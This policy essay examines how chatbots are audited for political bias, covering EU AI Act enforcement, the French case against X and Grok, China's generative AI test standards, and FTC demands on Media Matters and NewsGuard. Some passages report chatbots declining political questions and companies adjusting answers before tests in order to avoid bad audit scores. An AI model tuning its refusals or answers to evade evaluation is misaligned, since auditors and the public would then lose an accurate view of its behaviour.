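In July 2025, X called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. It denied Bothorel's accusation and objected to the researchers it said would examine the algorithm, one of whom, David Chavalarias, had led a campaign to help people leave X. Musk described the search of the Paris offices as a "political attack". The prosecutors say that they want X to comply with French law and that the case protects victims of crime.

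X's objection to the choice of expert is reasonable. Chavalarias may be well qualified, but a finding by someone who had campaigned against the platform would not persuade many people who already doubted the case. French politicians have also made the case look more political. In October 2026, the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of organizing online harassment of European leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). A prosecutor's book about the case, which is still open, adds to that impression.

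On the other hand, the investigating judges are independent of the government and can reject the prosecutors' requests. Hendrix also points out that much of the evidence against X is already public, since anyone could see the images and posts that Grok produced. That is a good answer to X's claim that the whole case is baseless, but it does little to support the original accusation about the algorithm, which depends on records that outsiders haven't seen.

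### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok. The European Commission's AI Office enforces them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it through an API or other means, including source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

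Some of the documents would be very useful in an audit of steering, but outside researchers have no right to see them. A developer must record its main design choices and the reasons for them, what it designed the model to optimize for, and how it obtained and selected the training data.

The AI Office can evaluate a model only to check whether a developer has complied with the act, after finding the documents insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk from one of the most capable models. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". A weak model can follow an instruction to favor a political party as easily as a strong one, so a company could argue that such an instruction falls outside the definition, even if it affected millions of users.

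The code of practice that accompanies these rules deals more directly with politics. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. It mentions possible damage to democratic processes.

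A company that secretly used its chatbot to turn voters against a candidate would fit this description well, but a modest lean or a narrow list of news sources would not, because the code mainly addresses how persuasive or deceptive a model can be. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code. The signatories' reports to the AI Office include the system prompt, as Chan noted, but the public has no general right to read them. The AI Office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any model's political slant.

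### The category for systems that influence votes

The AI Act also classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The election category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organizing a campaign. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep logs, and meet accuracy standards.

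These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act that summer and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will therefore not apply during the French presidential election in April and May 2027. The amendments did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and Orrick notes that they expanded its enforcement role. They also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The AI Act therefore now also covers part of what French prosecutors suspect Grok of doing.

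The Dutch authority thinks that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the high-risk requirements. The AI Act probably won't require this of ordinary chatbots, because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended use, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a voting guide. The creator of a site like keus.nl does offer one, but could say that it informs voters without trying to influence them.

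Secret steering makes the problem worse. A company that intended its chatbot to influence an election would probably not say so in its instructions. A regulator would need other evidence of that intention before it could apply the rules, but the requirement to keep much of that evidence comes from those same rules.

Companies will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor, even for systems that clearly belong in this category. National authorities can demand documents and training data, and in some circumstances source code. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses the grace period, under which systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. As with the extra risk assessments under the DSA, it is unclear whether an edit to a system prompt would count as a significant change.

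### Power and speed

The Dutch authority worked fastest, partly because it needed nothing from the companies.

| Authority | What it could compel | What the public has learned about political slant | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data protection authority | Nothing, in this test | Four chatbots greatly over-recommended two parties | Published eight days before the election |
| Paris prosecutors and judges | Searches, seizures and summonses, with little reach outside France | Nothing confirmed about X's algorithm | Search almost 13 months after the first reports, judicial investigation after almost 16 |
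| AI Office | Documents and access to models | Nothing so far | Powers since August 2026 |

Voters could act on the Dutch warning at once, but the companies were free to ignore it. A French court could eventually punish X, though probably long after the elections that prompted the complaints. The AI Office could combine some of the advantages of both by using quick public tests to decide which models to investigate. For example, it could ask the developer of the chatbot that exceeded 80% for its records on how it had trained the model to answer political questions. The AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk, though the AI Office would still decide whether to open an evaluation.

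## How political interests can capture an audit

An audit is captured when it serves the audited company or a political interest instead of the public. Companies gain influence mainly by paying the auditor, as they do under the DSA. Political interests can write their views into the definition of neutrality, appoint a sympathetic auditor, or investigate people who publish unwelcome findings. Public authorities can compel evidence that other auditors can't get, but they belong to governments, which may want chatbots to favor their own views. A company that expects a hostile verdict may also change its chatbot's answers before anyone tests them.

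### Definitions and appointments

An auditor who tests for neutrality has to apply somebody's definition of it. President Trump's order on federal purchasing requires "ideological neutrality" but, as Brookings points out, defines ideological bias broadly enough to include "unconscious bias" and "intersectionality". American conservatives criticize these ideas, and the order names no comparable ideas from the right. An agency that built its tests around the order's examples would look for left-wing slant and could easily miss right-wing slant. The order also separately requires accuracy, which applies to both sides and so limits the problem without removing it.

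The choice of auditor can matter as much as the definition. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party, so members of the other party can normally see the evidence and publish a dissent. Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and by early 2026 only two commissioners remained, both Republicans. The FTC later approved a settlement with Havas, an advertising agency, on one commissioner's vote because the other had recused himself. The settlement restricts advertising decisions based on "biased and politically motivated criteria". The eight states that joined the case all had Republican attorneys general.

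### China's tests

In China, the central government both audits AI models and steers them ideologically. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbots offered to the public to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony. The measures also prohibit content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The last category could cover almost any criticism of the government.

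In China, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the model's security and file it with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, describes how to do the assessment. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values. Those eight include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, so the heading covers both political dissent and material that chatbot companies elsewhere also block.

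The company first samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It compiles at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates them weekly. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them monthly. The main tests have numerical pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
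| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot must answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. This requirement goes beyond censorship, because the chatbot has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way.

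The 90% mark is less strict than it looks. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under socialist core values. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum share would be:

8 × 50 / 2,000 = 20%

A chatbot that failed half of those questions and no others would still score 90%. But ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains that the authorities also test language models directly, over several rounds, after the company's own assessment, whereas China's older registration of algorithms is largely a formality. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024).

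The filing process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* puts the cost at tens of thousands of yuan, which is trivial for a large company but not for a startup. Many cities require successful filing for financial support, so companies have a reason to comply beyond avoiding punishment. The authorities can warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend its service.

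The Chinese authorities have more power than most of the auditors in Europe and the United States. They can require a company to explain its training data, data-labeling rules and algorithms, and they can enforce corrections. But they are not independent of the government whose views they enforce. Companies subject to the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft it. The companies may have made the tests easier to pass, but they had no evident power to remove the political requirements.

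China publishes these rules, so the steering isn't secret in general, but a user can't tell which answers it has changed. It is also uncertain how strictly the authorities apply the whole standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, doubts that the standard's tougher measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

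### How companies avoid a bad verdict

Because the tests penalize blanket refusals, Chinese companies have had to find subtler methods. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* cites an employee of a company in Hangzhou who described months of trial and error. Some companies replace problematic answers in real time, a practice in which ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is reportedly a leader. A lab at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for GPT-4o. The gap probably reflects conformity with Chinese rules much more than any difference in how dangerous the products are.

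American companies have been free to let their chatbots refuse to answer political questions. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered Brookings's quiz questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined. When the researchers asked chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or didn't answer, but Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Refusing protects a company from a bad quiz score, though it can also be a reasonable response to being asked for a political opinion.

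Technology executives had courted President Trump in public, and Brookings looked for signs that their companies had also adjusted their chatbots to please his administration. It found no evidence that mainstream chatbots had moved right, except for Grok. The views of Grok's owner explain its shift at least as well as government pressure does. Brookings ran its tests in late 2025, before agencies had to apply the neutrality order, so any effect of the order might have come later.

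### The FTC and Media Matters

Officials can also investigate the auditor. In November 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors the media, reported that companies' advertisements on X had appeared next to antisemitic posts. X sued, alleging that Media Matters had manipulated the platform to produce this result. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, both Republicans, demanded the group's records, but federal courts blocked both demands as probable retaliation for its reporting. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, later questioned AI companies about how their chatbots had ranked Trump.

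The FTC sent its own demand to Media Matters in May 2025. According to the federal appeals court order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2025), the agency asked how the group evaluated news sources and demanded all of its studies of social media advertising, with the data and code. The FTC did not explain what violation it was investigating, although the law requires it to.

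A district judge blocked the demand on 15 August 2025, and on 23 October the appeals court voted 2–1 to leave that decision in force during the appeal. According to the order, shortly before Trump chose Andrew Ferguson to lead the FTC, Ferguson had urged the agency to act because "progressives" who were "fighting disinformation" would not give up. He had also hired staff who had disparaged Media Matters, including as "scum of the earth". Media Matters' partners had begun to avoid it, and the group had held back from reporting on an FTC decision.

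The majority stressed that its ruling was preliminary and that Media Matters would still face "daunting legal hurdles". No court reached a final decision. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that the FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026. Media Matters dropped its case on 4 May after the agency promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand.

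### NewsGuard and its customers

The FTC sent a civil investigative demand to NewsGuard, the company that later tested which news sites chatbots cite, on the same day it sent one to Media Matters. Ferguson gives the FTC's reasons in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. An advertiser can decide for itself to avoid a news site, but antitrust law may forbid competing advertising agencies from agreeing to boycott one. The FTC was investigating whether agencies had used shared lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate boycotts, and it thought NewsGuard had relevant information.

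Ferguson denied that the FTC was retaliating. The agency had 17 such demands outstanding, and the other recipients had not published what NewsGuard had. He argued that his earlier remarks about NewsGuard only expressed his enforcement priorities. Judge Justin Walker had accepted a similar argument in his dissent in the Media Matters case, calling such statements "what we expect of public servants".

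The antitrust theory is a legitimate reason to ask about NewsGuard's dealings with advertising agencies, but a weaker reason to ask how the company rates news sites. Officials who send many demands may still be choosing targets politically, since the recipients could share a reputation the officials dislike. The demand to Media Matters asked about 13 other organizations that track or rate websites, most of which had already drawn Elon Musk's public attention, according to Media Matters.

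NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages in response to a demand for records about its media ratings. It said its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. The company sued in February 2026. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC withdrew the demand in April because it had reached a settlement with the agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars the agencies from directing clients' spending according to "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC had already imposed similar terms on Omnicom as a condition of a merger.

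The settlement may be worse for NewsGuard than the demand, because it discourages its customers from using its ratings. The FTC didn't have to prove anything against NewsGuard to obtain the settlement. A government could use the same method against an AI auditor, for example by approving an AI company's merger only if the company stopped working with that auditor.

A district judge denied an injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm in October. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

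### Requests that governments don't disclose

A government that wants different answers from a chatbot may ask the company directly. In the summer of 2026, the Oversight Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or the chatbots' responses, and whether they had asked companies to produce or suppress particular information or to promote particular opinions. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that the agencies declined all the requests.

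| Reply | Agencies |
|---|---|
| No such information, or no relevant policy | All six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of the four in India, and the UK's Home Office and Ofcom |
| Legal exemptions, such as trade secrets or national security | India's Election Commission and London's Metropolitan Police |
| Too costly to answer | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| No formal reply | South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies |

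"Declined" covers very different replies. Twelve of the 16 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, although an agency without a policy could still have made informal requests. The Board also chose countries where freedom-of-information requests are practical, which excludes many of the governments most likely to apply pressure. The results therefore show how little the public can find out, but they don't measure how often governments interfere.

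Asare-Kyei is a member of the Board, which Meta created and funds. She writes that Meta had no role in the research. The funding matters less for this research than for the Board's test of chatbots, because anyone can repeat the research by sending the same requests and comparing the replies.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests they receive for users' conversations, and OpenAI publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. But Asare-Kyei found almost no information about the substance of governments' dealings with these companies. An auditor who found a slant in a chatbot's answers would have no public record showing whether a government had asked for it.

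### Auditors' own politics

An advocacy group that audits a model has a stake in the result. The America First Policy Institute campaigns against left-wing bias in AI, and Media Matters campaigns against conservative misinformation. Either could choose a test likely to support its campaign and leave unhelpful results unpublished.

An auditor's political interests are a reason to check its evidence, not to ignore it. In the appeals court, the FTC did not dispute the facts in Media Matters' article about X. The article showed that certain advertisements had appeared next to antisemitic posts, but not how often ordinary users saw this. Similarly, a screenshot of a biased chatbot answer can be accurate but unrepresentative of the chatbot's usual answers.

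Academics have a similar credibility problem. Surveys of American professors have long found many more liberals than conservatives, so a conservative may reasonably wonder whether researchers' politics affect which questions they ask or where they place the political center. Peer review may not correct for this if the reviewers share those politics.

A good reply is that academics produced much of the evidence that chatbots lean left, which a researcher trying to protect the left would hardly want to publish. Other people can also rerun a test if its prompts and answers are public. But rerunning it won't reveal questions nobody thought to ask. And if Törnberg and Schimmel are right about sycophancy, even a fair academic might get different answers than a conservative voter would.

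### Safeguards in the design of a test

Auditors can publish their questions and scoring rules before they begin, much as Guess and colleagues registered the design of their experiment on Meta's feeds. The best evidence that this helps comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among trials published before 2000, when researchers generally didn't have to register their main outcome in advance, 57% reported a benefit, compared with 8% of later trials. Other changes in research may explain part of the drop.

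An AI auditor could keep companies from training on the test questions by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the test beforehand and releasing the questions afterward. This wouldn't correct a biased standard, however, since China publishes its pass marks in advance and they still serve the government.

Panels with members from several parties make it harder for one side to define neutrality. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. On most topics, both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant, though Republicans perceived a larger one. The finding is hard to dismiss as partisan because members of both parties agreed on the direction. But a panel protects only the parties it includes. If supporters of the two parties that Dutch chatbots favored had judged the chatbots'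 voting advice, they might have overlooked the harm to smaller parties.

Auditors can also give every company the same test, which makes it easier to see selective enforcement, such as an attorney general questioning only companies whose chatbots ranked his party's president last. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users leaves officials less choice about which companies face its strictest rules, although the European Commission still chooses whom to investigate. Equal treatment offers no protection when the test itself is partisan, as in China, where a startup and Alibaba both have to uphold socialist core values.

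### Limits on the auditor's power

An auditor who can't order changes is less useful to a government that wants to steer a chatbot. The Dutch data protection authority had no such power, which made its warning about voting advice easier to trust but also easy to ignore. Taking away the power to order changes may not be enough to prevent political capture, because an auditor who can seize records can still intimidate people. Ferguson argued that the FTC's demands carry no penalty until a court enforces them, but the judges in the Media Matters case accepted evidence that the demand was already doing harm.

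Court review has the strongest record of stopping investigations that look political. Media Matters obtained its injunction against the FTC 87 days after receiving the agency's demand. In May 2026, another judge paused FTC investigations of two medical organizations that support gender-affirming care, finding that the organizations were likely to succeed on their retaliation claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026).

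The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian-leaning group, calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to block an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports Media Matters' argument that a Supreme Court decision in favor of an anti-abortion pregnancy center may make such early challenges easier. If so, groups on both the left and the right could benefit.

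Courts also act too late for some targets. NewsGuard had spent heavily on lawyers before the FTC dropped its demand, and a lawsuit can itself be a way to intimidate. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that one such suit had already silenced people by the time it ended.

With several auditors, a government or company would have to influence all of them to control the findings. Brookings and the America First Policy Institute disagree about what government should do, yet both report that most mainstream chatbots lean left. Their agreement is less independent than it seems, because Brookings copied the wording of David Rozado's 2024 tests, and the institute's figure of 23 models out of 24 matches results Rozado published the same year. A flaw in his method could affect both.

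Brookings recommends a shared industry standard for measuring political bias, with outside evaluation. This would make results easier to compare, but anyone who gained control of the standard could influence every audit that used it. Auditors could reduce that risk by adding their own questions to a shared set.
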